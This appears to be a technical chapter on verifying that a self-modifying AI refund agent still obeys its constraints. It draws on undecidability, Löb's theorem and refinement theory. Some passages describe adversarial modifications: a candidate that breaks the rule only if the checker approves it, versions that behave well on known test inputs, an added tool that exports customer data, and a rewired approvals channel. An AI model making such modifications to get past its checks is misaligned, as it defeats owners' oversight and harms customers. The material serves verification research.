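The shop would like a single program that can always tell whether the refund agent would still obey its rule after any proposed modification. Some researchers argue that nobody can build such a program, however good the tools become. One kind of argument draws on the theory of computation, which limits what any checker can decide. The other concerns self-trust. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot, in general, prove that a successor acting on the same kind of proofs will be right.

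### A perfect checker would solve the halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. If such an algorithm, H, existed, someone could write a program that runs H on its own code, then runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong either way. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare H to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. An author can look up the entry for their own book and do the opposite.

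The same limit applies to modifications. Take any program p and turn it into a candidate, C(p), that works as follows.

1. It serves customers exactly as the predecessor does.
2. After each message, it also runs one more step of p in a sandbox, where p can't affect anything else.
3. If p ever stops, the agent pays a refund without approval.

If p runs forever, the candidate's visible behaviour is identical to the predecessor's. If p stops after 5,000 steps, a long enough series of messages leads to an unapproved payment. So

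C(p) keeps the rule ⇔ p never stops.

A checker that was always right about C(p) would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. This holds whether "still satisfies every constraint" means constraint preservation, trace inclusion or substitutability, because C(p) meets all three obligations if p runs forever and fails all three if p stops.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises this to every semantic property, meaning one that depends only on what a program computes and not on how it is written. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. "Never pays without approval" is a semantic property, whereas "has fewer than 500 lines" describes the program's text and is easy to check. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a related result about deciding whether a proposed modification improves a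 given base agent. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to show that no agent can contain a procedure that always correctly identifies which agents count as generally intelligent.

For safety properties, the difficulty is entirely in certifying the safe modifications. Any breach shows up in some finite run, so a program that tries every possible series of messages, in order of increasing length, will eventually find a breach if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, so the program can never report that the modification is safe.

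### Gumbau Mezquita's result on persistence

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to systems that keep changing. He gives every program a number and describes self-modification as a transition operator Φ, a computable rule that takes the number x of the current program and returns Φ(x), the number of the next one. The theorem is about the set

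PRESERVE = { x : x is safe ⇔ Φ(x) is safe }.

No algorithm can decide which programs belong to PRESERVE if three conditions hold. First, the next program's behavior must depend only on the current program's behavior, not on how the current program is written. Second, a program that never returns any output must count as unsafe and must stay unsafe after Φ modifies it. Third, Φ must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Membership in PRESERVE is then a semantic property. The program without output has this property and the safe program that becomes unsafe lacks it, so Rice's theorem applies.

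Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know the current program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. He also concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing. Such a system is no longer general in his sense, so developers would have to choose between generality and a lasting certificate.

Neither conclusion follows from the theorem. PRESERVE also contains programs that are unsafe now and stay unsafe, so an algorithm may fail to decide membership only because it can't determine whether the current program is safe. In Gumbau Mezquita's own example, a program is safe if it returns an answer for every input, and Φ changes it to answer only the input 0. No program is safe after that change, so if we know that the current program is safe, we can always correctly answer that the next one is unsafe.

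A different example restores the first conclusion. Suppose the current refund agent obeys its rule and recites the text of some program p to any customer who asks, and the modification turns this agent into C(p). The current agent is safe whatever p is, but the modified agent is safe only if p never stops. For this operator, knowing that the current version is safe doesn't make the question decidable.

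The second conclusion is false. A counterexample is an agent whose nth version greets customers with the number n and is otherwise unchanged. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet a short proof shows that no version pays without approval. This is not general self-improvement, but *SEVerA* gives a more serious example. Its planner may rewrite the agent program in any way that passes the verifier, and every version it adopts has a proof.

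Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem may not apply to an agent that can use only a small, fixed set of transformations, but adds that such an agent gives up some capacity to improve. He objects to requiring a proof with each change because the agent loses legitimate actions whose proofs are too complex and has to stop and wait during every check. These are real drawbacks, but an owner may be willing to accept them.

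### What a sound checker gives up

A checker is sound if it never approves an unsafe modification, and complete if it approves every safe one. Rice's theorem shows that no checker can be sound, complete and certain to finish. Engineers usually give up completeness. Dafny's verifier, for instance, rejects any program it can't prove correct, including some correct ones.

An agent that wanted to break the rule would gain nothing by proposing C(p) to such a gate, because the gate would approve it only with a proof that p never stops. Suppose p searches for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is greater than 2, and stops if it finds any. Fermat's Last Theorem says there are none, so C(p) is safe. But a sound checker would need a complete formal proof of the theorem to approve C(p), and nobody had one before 2026. The shop would have lost very little by rejecting this candidate.

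*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. It defines a certification method as any procedure that lists only agents that are safe on a given input. The procedure may run forever without reaching a verdict on other agents. For every such method, the proof uses the method to construct an agent that is safe on every input but missing from the list.

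Melo and colleagues describe an adversarial candidate that helps to explain why. The candidate has a copy of the checker and a copy of its own code. It serves customers normally while it runs the checker on itself, and it makes a payment without approval only if the checker passes it. A sound checker can't pass this candidate, because doing so would make the candidate unsafe. The candidate therefore never breaks the rule, but the checker must reject it or never finish. The shop could add this candidate to a list that the checker always passes, but the same construction would then produce another safe candidate that the enlarged checker couldn't pass.

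These theorems don't establish how often a sound checker would reject a modification that someone wants. That rate depends on which modifications agents propose, and an agent can write its changes in a form that is easy to verify. The *SEVerA* experiments are good evidence that the loss from such rejections can be small, though only for small programs and for contracts that a computer can evaluate. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* also accepts that the safety of one particular agent is a single statement, which someone could in principle prove.

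### Supervisors that need supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita argues that if no fixed algorithm can certify a general AI, having a second AI supervise it and a third supervise the second only moves the problem to the last supervisor. A supervisor weaker than the agent can observe only part of the agent's behaviour, and a modification could break the rule in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to cover all of it must itself be a general AI. If that supervisor also modifies itself, nobody can certify that it will remain correct, so the top system in any finite chain of supervisors has no certificate. He directs this argument at scalable oversight, a research programme in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, for example by debating each other.

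A proof checker can be an adequate supervisor without being general or modifying itself, contrary to what the argument assumes. It only checks that each line of a proof follows from earlier lines, which a small, fixed program can do even if the proof is about a much more capable system. The agent has the harder task of finding the proof. A tower of supervisors can therefore end with a checker that never changes. People still have to examine that checker and decide whether to trust it, but they don't have to predict how it will change.

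Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any verifier which finishes in finite time can inspect only finitely many inputs, so it must have a blind spot. This is true of a verifier that runs a program and observes the results, but one that analyzes the code can cover infinitely many inputs at once, just as a proof that 2n is even covers every whole number n.

His theorem about evasion is therefore about testing. If a scheme observes a finite set of inputs and approves every program that behaves correctly on them, there is a sequence of versions that all break the rule and are all approved. He constructs this sequence by making each version behave correctly on the inputs that the scheme will check and badly on all others, which requires knowing the test inputs in advance. A gate that draws fresh inputs for each candidate, like that of Wu and colleagues, would catch such a version quickly if it scored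 violations, unless the bad inputs were very rare.

Gumbau Mezquita points out another risk, which exists even with a perfect verifier. If the new version starts work before the verifier has finished, it will be dealing with customers before it has been certified. The shop can avoid this by keeping the old version running until the verifier has finished.

### Finite machines

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. A program running alone on a machine with b bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵇ states. If it hasn't stopped after 2ᵇ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. So if the shop limits p to b bits, someone could in principle find out whether C(p) is safe.

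Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can verify an arbitrary AI, but recommend building systems that are certain to reach a final state within a limited number of steps. Their constraint is a judge, a program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If inputs have L bits, a checker can run the AI on all 2ᴸ of them and pass each output to the judge. This always gives an answer, but it may take far too long. A message of 40 characters, at 8 bits each, has 320 bits, so there are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible messages, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

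Melo and colleagues therefore also propose methods that don't need exhaustive search. Developers can start with components proved to satisfy the constraint and combine them only through operations that preserve it, so everything they build this way is safe. Or they can run the judge on every output and replace each rejected output with a harmless one, much as *SEVerA* does with its fallback. This filter works with any model that is certain to halt, provided someone can write the judge.

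A 2024 version of the work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, discusses models used inside agents. A single call to a language model ends because the software limits the length of the reply, but an agent calls the model in a loop that might never end. A judge that checks single replies may also not cover the behavior of the whole loop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They acknowledge that halting doesn't make an agent obey its constraints and only makes it possible in principle to find out whether it does.

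Gumbau Mezquita answers with Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which shows that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. He agrees that exhaustive search can certify one fixed finite system. But he argues that a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee that holds for whatever finite configuration it produces next, and that no algorithm can decide safety across all finite configurations. He adds that checking even one fixed system takes infeasibly long in the worst case.

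The argument from Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns a stronger guarantee than the shop needs, because the shop only has to decide about one candidate at a time. If the shop also limits the agent's total memory, including its code, the agent and all its possible successors on that machine form one large finite system. The theorem would matter if the agent could acquire hardware without limit. The objection about time is stronger, because even a small agent has far too many states to search. Practical verifiers avoid this search by reasoning from a program's structure, which works for many programs but fails for others.

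### Löb's theorem

Suppose p searches for a contradiction in the checker's own axioms. If the axioms are consistent, p never stops and C(p) is safe. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The checker could therefore never approve C(p), even with unlimited time.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, extends this limit. Let S be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □A for "S proves A". Someone who reasons in S would presumably like to accept □A → A for every statement A, which amounts to saying that whatever S proves is true. The theorem states:

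If S proves □A → A, then S proves A.

So S can confirm that it is reliable about A only if it can already prove A. The proof relies on a few facts, which Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, identifies as the conditions that produce the theorem in any logic:

- If S proves A, then S proves □A.
- S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- S proves □A → □□A.
- There is a sentence ψ for which S proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → A). Roughly, ψ means "if S proves this sentence, then A".

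Now assume that S proves □A → A. Then S also proves each of these lines:

1. □ψ → □(□ψ → A), because ψ implies □ψ → A.
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □A), by the second fact.
3. □ψ → □A, because □ψ implies □□ψ.
4. □ψ → A, by the assumption.
5. ψ, because line 4 is equivalent to ψ.
6. □ψ, because S has just proved ψ.
7. A, from lines 4 and 6.

If A is the false statement 0 = 1, then □A → A means that S is consistent. The theorem then gives Gödel's result, because a system that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1.

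### An agent that cannot endorse its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed what this means for an agent that acts only on proofs. Suppose the refund agent takes an action only after proving in S that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same policy. The successor will invent payment routines that the predecessor can't foresee, and the predecessor has to prove that the successor is safe before switching it on. For each possible action b, the situation is this:

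What the successor's code shows: successor does b → □Safe(b)
What the predecessor has to prove: successor does b → Safe(b)
The missing step: □Safe(b) → Safe(b)

By Löb's theorem, S proves the missing step only for actions that it can already prove safe. The predecessor would therefore have to examine every action the successor might take, which defeats the purpose of having a faster successor. It can't conclude that the successor is safe from the fact that the successor acts only on proofs, even though it relies on the same proofs itself. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys it alongside other difficulties that arise because an agent is part of the world it reasons about.

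*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes an easier case, in which an agent builds an assistant that only proves theorems. When the assistant reports that it has proved an action safe, the agent can't conclude that the action is safe, so it has to get the proof and check it line by line. Changing the agent's rule so that it may also act when it knows a safety proof exists solves this problem. But this change isn't enough when the agent builds a successor that acts on its own, because the agent then has to vouch for all the successor's future judgements at once.

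### Ways around the obstacle and what they cost

One solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be a basic theory of arithmetic. T₁ adds axioms saying that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ does the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can endorse a successor that reasons in T₉₉, because the missing step, that whatever T₉₉ proves is true, is now an axiom. No theory has to prove its own soundness, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle. But the agent can prove less after every modification, even if the modifications were meant to improve it, and after a hundred of them it is down to T₀ and can't endorse another successor in this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents that avoid this decline, but Weaver finds that both have "a nonstandard flavor" and thinks this is probably unavoidable.

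Weaver's own approach replaces truth with assertibility. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Write W(A) for "A is assertible". Weaver's system can prove

□A → W(A)

for every statement A, where □ now means provability in this system. The agent also follows the rule that if A permits an action, W(A) permits it as well. When its assistant reports a proof that an action is safe, the agent can therefore act without seeing the proof. The system avoids contradiction because it has no general rule for getting from W(A) back to A, and because it gives up the principle that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

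An agent designed this way acts on "there is a justification for believing this is safe", which is weaker than "this is safe". Weaver proves that if the theory the system is built on is sound, meaning that its axioms are true, then no false statement of arithmetic is assertible in the system. Consistency is not enough, because ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, yet 0 = 1 is assertible in the system built on it. Every claim that an action is safe would then be assertible too, and the agent could do anything. Someone outside the system has to judge whether the axioms are true.

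Weaver's simplest suggestion is to have the successor only prove theorems while the old version keeps control of actions. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite.

He also constructs an endless chain of agents that do act. Agent i may act only if it can prove that the action makes the goal assertible κᵢ times over, where "assertible twice" means W(W(goal)). Each number is one larger than the next, so κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. The first agent can show that if the second agent acts, the second agent has a proof that the goal is assertible κ₂ times over. The proved claim is also assertible, which adds one more W, so the goal is assertible κ₂ + 1 = κ₁ times over, as the first agent's rule requires.

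Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease by one forever without falling below zero, so Weaver treats the κᵢ as symbols with no definite values. Any finite set of the equations can be solved with ordinary whole numbers, so the full set doesn't produce a contradiction. But nobody can say how many layers of "assertible" separate an agent's licence from the goal itself, which makes it hard to know what the chain guarantees in practice.

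Ahrenbach instead changes the logic of belief, by dropping the condition that corresponds to □A → □□A. In his logics, an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. It must consider it possible that its beliefs amount to knowledge, but it need not be sure. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem no longer follows, whereas several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences. These logics may describe human reasoners well, but they don't much help an agent that acts on formal proofs. A program can always recheck a proof, so □A → □□A is a theorem for provability in arithmetic and can't be dropped. Ahrenbach also doesn't apply the logics to the choice of a successor.

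Other work does not base trust on proof. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* compares expected utilities to examine when an agent would gain no more than a small amount ε by modifying itself. Any error in the agent's predictions of its own future choices adds directly to ε, so the agent is stable in the long run only if that error shrinks towards zero as it learns. Even then, the result, like Schmidhuber's theorem, is about expected utility and not constraints.

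### When the obstacle applies

The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent has to trust in advance the proofs that its successor will use to justify actions. It applies to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine because a proof about one rewrite has to cover later rewrites, which the machine will justify with further proofs.

The Concordat library compares two refund agents by exploring a finite number of state pairs. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the agents' protocols are finite tables, not arbitrary programs. Löb's theorem doesn't either, because the result doesn't depend on whether anything the new agent later proves is true. Nor does Löb's theorem rule out the approach in *SEVerA*, where an outside verifier, Dafny, checks each agent program. Dafny can't prove its own soundness, but its users can have other reasons to trust it, such as having examined its rules. Löb's theorem also doesn't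 rule out relying on a fixed payment gateway, because the gateway's theorem covers every action a successor might choose, whatever reasoning led to it.

People who work on these problems disagree about how much the obstacle matters for building safe AI. One commenter in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the thread that announced the 2013 paper, says it is "neither obvious nor certain" that solving the problem would help, but values it for being precisely stated. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* considers the research important for AI that improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. For less ambitious systems, this commenter would rather assume a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, which might make desirable properties easier to prove.

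Sooner or later, an agent may propose to replace the checker itself, perhaps with a faster one that uses a different formal system, S′. The shop doesn't need S to prove its own soundness in order to approve this. It needs a proof in S that every proof in S′ can be converted into a proof in S of the same statement:

□′A → □A, for every A.

Löb's theorem doesn't rule out a proof that every S′ proof can be converted into an S proof, since the theorem concerns the step from "A is provable" to "A is true". Given such a proof, if the shop already has good reason to trust S, it has equally good reason to trust S′. If S′ can prove things that S can't, no such conversion exists, and people have to judge the new axioms for themselves.

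## Which constraints refinement preserves and which it loses

Trace inclusion preserves every trace property that the predecessor had, including those nobody listed. But some constraints are not trace properties, and trace inclusion may not preserve them. The proof also assumes complete runs, the same set of actions and the same environment, and a self-modifying agent can change all of these.

### Prohibitions

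*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives "never write to the network after reading a file" as an example of a prohibition. Any breach shows in a finite run, such as "read file, write to network", so comparing finite runs is enough to check that the successor obeys every prohibition its predecessor obeyed.

### Duties

Suppose the shop also requires the agent to report every incident, such as a payment to the wrong person, to a manager. The predecessor may serve other customers first, but it always reports eventually. A candidate differs only in that it deletes the reporting tool. The predecessor could have produced any finite run of this candidate while its report was still outstanding, so a comparison of finite runs accepts the change.

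An agent that does nothing would pass a trace refinement test, just as it passes the simulation test. CSP, a mathematical language for describing programs that communicate, calls this program STOP. *Translating between models of concurrency* (2019) explains that STOP refines every other program because traces record what a program may do, not what it must do.

The usual repair in CSP is to record what a program refuses as well. A failure is a pair (σ, X). It means that after the visible actions σ, the program can reach a state where it has no internal steps left and refuses every action in X. Stable failures refinement requires

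traces(candidate) ⊆ traces(predecessor) and failures(candidate) ⊆ failures(predecessor).

The candidate without a reporting tool has the failure (incident, {report}). The predecessor doesn't, because `report` stays available until the agent uses it. The check therefore rejects the candidate.

A different candidate keeps the reporting tool but rereads its own logs forever after an incident. It always has another internal step to take, so it has no failures after the incident, and stable failures refinement accepts it. *Correct and Efficient Antichain Algorithms for Refinement Checking* (Laveaux, Groote and Willemse, 2019) gives a similar example, a cash machine that may poll the customer's bank forever. Failures-divergences refinement rejects both because it also compares divergences, the runs after which a program can continue internally without end. The candidate may have only the divergences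 that its predecessor has.

However, failures-divergences refinement doesn't guarantee trace inclusion, so it can lose a prohibition. By convention, a program that may have entered an endless internal loop counts as capable of anything afterwards. If the predecessor can get stuck in such a loop after `verify`, a candidate could pay without approval at that point and still pass the refinement check. The shop should therefore check trace inclusion too.

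Neither relation rules out a candidate that always has `report` available but always serves another customer first. Ruling it out requires a fairness condition, under which the agent must eventually take any action that stays available from some point on. The shop then has to compare complete runs, including endless ones, because matching the two agents step by step would find a match for every step of the postponement. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) adds a progress condition to simulation for such cases.

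Checking refusals is PSPACE-hard, as is checking plain trace inclusion, but Laveaux and colleagues note that the refinement checker FDR can handle quite large state spaces. They also found that an earlier algorithm for failures-divergences refinement used a nonstandard definition and was incorrect even by that definition, which gives anyone relying on a checker some reason to test it. *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B* (2025) aims to automate failures-divergences refinement checks for Event-B, a modelling language for software.

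Describing the agent accurately is probably the larger difficulty. If the language model can skip the call to `report`, the predecessor has the failure (incident, {report}), so a candidate that never reports is acceptable. To preserve the duty to report, the shop needs either ordinary code that sends the report whatever the model does, or a specification to check candidates against instead of the predecessor.

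Adding a deadline is often an easier repair, because it turns the duty into a prohibition. If the traces include the hourly ticks of a clock that the agent can't stop, an agent that does nothing after an incident produces the trace "incident, 24 ticks, no report". A predecessor that met its deadlines could not have produced this trace, so the idle agent fails an ordinary trace inclusion check.

### Secrets and the refinement paradox

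Suppose customers can ask whether the manager is free for a call, but the manager's calendar is confidential. The predecessor can't read the calendar, so it answers at random. The candidate reads the calendar before answering.

| Manager's calendar | Predecessor's possible answers | Candidate's answer |
|---|---|---|
| meeting | "free" or "busy" | "busy" |
| empty | "free" or "busy" | "free" |

The predecessor could already produce both of the candidate's traces, so trace inclusion holds. But a customer who gets the answer "busy" now knows that the manager has a meeting, because the candidate, unlike the predecessor, can't give that answer on an empty day. Neither trace is a leak on its own, since whether the secret is safe depends on which other traces are possible.

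Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. As *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts, Jacob showed in 1989 that a refinement can fail to preserve the secrecy of its specification. McLean was the first to formalise security policies as properties of whole sets of traces, and Clarkson and Schneider named such properties hyperproperties. If T is the set of a system's traces, the difference is this:

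T satisfies the trace property P if T ⊆ P.
T satisfies the hyperproperty H if T ∈ H.

If a system's set of traces T satisfies a trace property P, meaning T ⊆ P, it still does after traces are removed. But removing traces can violate a hyperproperty H, which is a set of permitted trace sets, because the smaller set may not be in H. Refinement by trace inclusion therefore preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are closed under subsets, meaning that if a system satisfies one, so does every system whose traces are a subset of that system's traces.

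Whether secrecy survives refinement therefore depends on how the shop defines it. Generalised noninterference requires that for any two traces t₁ and t₂, the system also has a trace with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public events of t₂. The predecessor satisfies this, but the candidate doesn't. If t₁ is "meeting, busy" and t₂ is "empty, free", the system must also have the trace "meeting, free", which the candidate can't produce.

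Observational determinism is stricter. It requires two runs that look the same to the customer at the start to look the same throughout. Every run of a candidate that passes trace inclusion is also a run of its predecessor, so if the predecessor satisfies this rule, the candidate does too. An agent that always answers "I'll ask the manager" satisfies it. The random predecessor doesn't, and neither does an agent whose wording varies between runs, as a language model's usually does. The shop could apply the rule to a fixed set of replies instead of free text.

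### Relations that preserve secrecy

If the shop needs a weaker definition of secrecy, it can use a refinement relation designed to preserve it. *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (Mantel, 2001) provides operators for this. A designer chooses which steps to remove from a system, and the operator removes further steps or keeps some of the chosen ones, so that situations that looked the same to an outsider still do. In the calendar example, removing "free" on days with a meeting would mean removing it on empty days too. The agent would then always answer "busy", which is unhelpful but reveals nothing.

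*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two programs running at the same time. One sends messages to the other's queue, and the policy forbids any information from flowing back to the sender. The specification silently drops a message if the queue is full. One implementation instead returns an error code to the sender, which reveals something about the receiver. Standard refinement can still accept this implementation, because the proof may compare only the messages in the queues and ignore the error code.

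Sun and colleagues' method requires each implementation step to meet one of two conditions. Either it changes nothing an observer could notice, or it matches a specification step that the security policy also allows or also forbids. In the second case, the implementation step may reveal something only if the matching step does. If the specification is secure, an implementation that meets these conditions is too. The policy can also permit information to flow through an approved intermediary, such as a shop manager who may release some details to customers. Sun and colleagues found that these proofs took little more work than standard refinement proofs, but someone must first write down what each party can observe.

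Secrecy proofs can be more complicated because they compare pairs of runs. For one such property, the direct proof must relate two runs of the new program to two runs of the old one. *Verifying that a compiler preserves concurrent value-dependent information-flow security* (2019) splits this proof into an ordinary comparison of one run with one run, plus some smaller conditions. *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (2019) also compares two copies of the new program with two copies of the old. Its example program reads a secret into a variable and later erases it by multiplying the variable by zero. A compiler or an agent that removed the multiplication as useless would leave the secret in memory.

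The shop can also check the candidate's secrecy without reference to its predecessor. A verifier runs two copies of the candidate side by side, with the same customer messages and different calendars, and checks whether the replies differ. This is an ordinary safety check on the combined system, which is larger than the candidate alone. Soni's model of a control ring has 291 states, for instance, and two copies together have up to 84,681. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the method works for every secrecy rule whose violation shows in a fixed number of finite runs, which includes observational determinism but not generalised noninterference. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, Lamport and Schneider (2021) extend the method to a larger class of rules that includes the security conditions they had encountered, and use existing verification tools to check them.

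### Rates and averages

Another candidate might answer "busy" with 90% probability on days with a meeting and 10% on empty days. It can still produce all four combinations of calendar and answer, so generalised noninterference holds. Yet if half of all days have a meeting, a customer who gets the answer "busy" can be 90% sure that the manager has one. A relation that records only which traces are possible can't detect this leak.

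The same weakness affects limits on averages. Suppose the predecessor replies after one minute in 99 conversations out of 100 and after an hour in the other. The average is 1.59 minutes, within a limit of two. A candidate that always takes an hour passes trace inclusion, since the predecessor sometimes took an hour too. Trace inclusion lets a candidate choose the worst permitted option every time. The shop could instead require every reply to arrive within a minute. That constraint would survive because it is a prohibition, but it would also forbid the occasional slow reply that the average allowed.

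Probabilistic refinement compares the probabilities of traces. *Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (Fijalkow, Kiefer and Shirmohammadi, 2015) studies systems in which some steps are choices and others happen by chance. A strategy is a rule for making the choices, and once it is fixed, every trace has a definite probability. The candidate refines the specification if, for every strategy of the candidate, some strategy of the specification gives every trace the same probability. So if the specification keeps the chance of a late reply below 1% under all its strategies, any candidate that refines it does too.

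Fijalkow and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide this relation in general, even when the candidate has no choices. If the specification has no choices, an algorithm can decide it in polynomial time. But the candidate must then reproduce the specification's probabilities exactly, so it can't become faster on average without failing the check. Both cases also require known probabilities, which nobody has for a language model talking to customers. Trials are therefore the practical way to check rates that depend on the language model's answers, and they can allow a candidate to improve on its predecessor.

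### New actions

A new tool is the hardest case for an improving agent, because a comparison of its traces with its predecessor's has to account for actions the predecessor didn't have. This case is also common, since *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents whose tool libraries grow but never shrink.

Research on object-oriented programming offers two basic ways to check whether a system with new actions still behaves as before. *Inheritance of Behavior*, by Basten and van der Aalst, calls them protocol inheritance and projection inheritance. Protocol inheritance blocks the new actions and compares the remaining behavior with the original. Projection inheritance lets the system use the new actions but hides them during the comparison.

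Blocking new operations during the comparison is too weak a check for an agent that will use its new tools. Wehrheim's *Behavioural Subtyping and Property Preservation* gives the example of a cash machine that requires a PIN before it pays out. A new version can also print the customer's balance without a PIN, and after printing, the customer can go straight to a withdrawal without entering one. If the check blocks balance printing, the new machine behaves like the old one. If the check instead hides balance printing, so that it can happen but doesn't appear in the trace, the new machine can produce the trace "insert card, choose amount, deliver money". The old machine could never do this, so the check rejects the new version.

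Hiding isn't enough either. Suppose the refund agent gives itself a tool called `export_customers`, which sends the whole customer list to an outside address. The agent can use the tool in the state `verified`, and the tool leaves it in `verified`. One of its traces is then

verify, export_customers, propose, approve.

Hiding the new action, `export_customers`, leaves the sequence "verify, propose, approve", which the predecessor allowed. The Concordat library also hides actions unknown to the parent, so it accepts the tool. In Sikaroudi's notation, the walk stays at (`verified`, {`verified`}) while the agent exports the customer list from the shop. Wehrheim also defines a relation that compares what the two systems refuse. This relation accepts the tool too, because `export_customers` never prevents the agent from doing anything it could do before.

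A comparison that hides no actions rejects `export_customers`, but it also rejects every other new tool. A harmless `order_lookup` that returns to `verified` has the same place in the protocol as the export tool. The two protocols differ only in the name of one action, so a check that uses only the protocols can't tell the harmless tool from the export tool.

A better approach is to map each new action to the effects that the old constraints already mention. The shop's constraints are about paying money, reading customer data and sending data to people. It can describe the tools in these terms:

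| Tool | Effects |
|---|---|
| `order_lookup` | read this customer's orders |
| `export_customers` | read every customer's data; send it outside the shop |
| `issue_credit` | pay money |

Let m(t) be the sequence of effects that results from replacing each action in a trace t with its effects. The check is then

m(t) satisfies φ, for every trace t of the candidate.

If φ allows customer data to go only to the customer it concerns, the check rejects `export_customers` and accepts `order_lookup`. If φ forbids payment without approval, the check rejects any protocol that allows `issue_credit` before an approval, even though the predecessor had no tool of that name. Liskov and Wing use a stricter form of the same idea. They require an explanation of each extra operation that reproduces everything the operation does, while the map covers only effects that matter to a constraint.

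The map must include every relevant effect a tool can have, because a missing effect can let a harmful tool pass. Listing extra effects makes the shop lose some harmless tools. A tool that runs arbitrary code could have almost any effect, so the check will usually reject it unless a sandbox limits what the code can do. The agent also shouldn't write the map for its own tools. The monitor Tether avoids this by working out effects such as "copy" and "upload" from the operating system's records.

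Some tools have effects that no constraint mentions. If a candidate learns to phone customers, the shop has no rule against calling them at three in the morning, because the predecessor couldn't make calls. The predecessor would have satisfied such a rule, but only because it never phoned anyone. Wehrheim points out that a new version can't inherit properties about operations the old one lacked. A cautious gate would therefore refuse any tool with an unlisted effect until a person has written rules for it, so agents couldn't take up entirely new kinds of activity without human work.

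### Changed environments

A constraint may also hold only because of the agent's surroundings. Suppose the refund agent treats any message in its approvals channel as a manager's decision, which is safe as long as only managers can write there. A candidate connects the channel to the shop's public email address so that managers can approve refunds from their phones. The agent handles approvals as before, but customers can now send them too.

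Let P ∥ E stand for the predecessor P working in an environment E, and C ∥ E for the candidate C in the same environment. If Traces(C) ⊆ Traces(P), then

Traces(C ∥ E) ⊆ Traces(P ∥ E) ⊆ φ.

This doesn't show that the constraint holds in C ∥ E′, where E′ is the new environment with public email. Even an unchanged agent could break the constraint there. The proof would extend to E′ if everything that can happen in E′ could also happen in E, but customers couldn't send approvals in E.

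The environment also includes other users and programs. In another example by Sun and colleagues, a program adds one to a counter before checking whether it may send a message, and subtracts one if it may not. On a single processor where nothing else runs until the call has finished, the temporary change can't be observed. On several processors, another program can read the counter before the subtraction and detect the forbidden attempt. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) similarly describes a correct implementation of a shared stack that can leak a secret if an attacker controls the order in which programs run.

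Duties can fail in the same way. Wehrheim describes a black-and-white printer that gains a colour function. The old function still works for a single user who never requests colour, but with two users, one person's waiting colour job can block the other's black-and-white request. A refund agent that serves one customer at a time could develop the same fault if a candidate served several at once.

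To guard against such failures, the shop has to write down its assumptions and recheck them whenever a candidate gains a new connection or a new group of users. It can monitor some assumptions, such as who writes to the approvals channel, and stop the agent when one fails. However, no comparison of the two agents can protect against the failure of an assumption about the environment that nobody listed.

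The table shows which relation each type of constraint needs. "Finite models", such as Concordat's protocols, describe an agent with a limited number of states.

| Constraint | Relation needed | Can it be checked? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: no payment before approval | Inclusion of finite traces | Yes, for finite models |
| Duty that the agent must never refuse: reporting stays available | Failures-divergences refinement together with trace inclusion | Yes, for finite models |
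| Duty that must eventually happen: every incident gets a report | Inclusion of complete runs, with fairness conditions | Yes, for finite models, but a finite log can't prove a breach unless there is a deadline |
| Secrecy: replies don't depend on the calendar | Trace inclusion if the predecessor was observationally deterministic; otherwise a secrecy-preserving refinement | Often, by comparing pairs of runs, once someone has specified what each party can observe |
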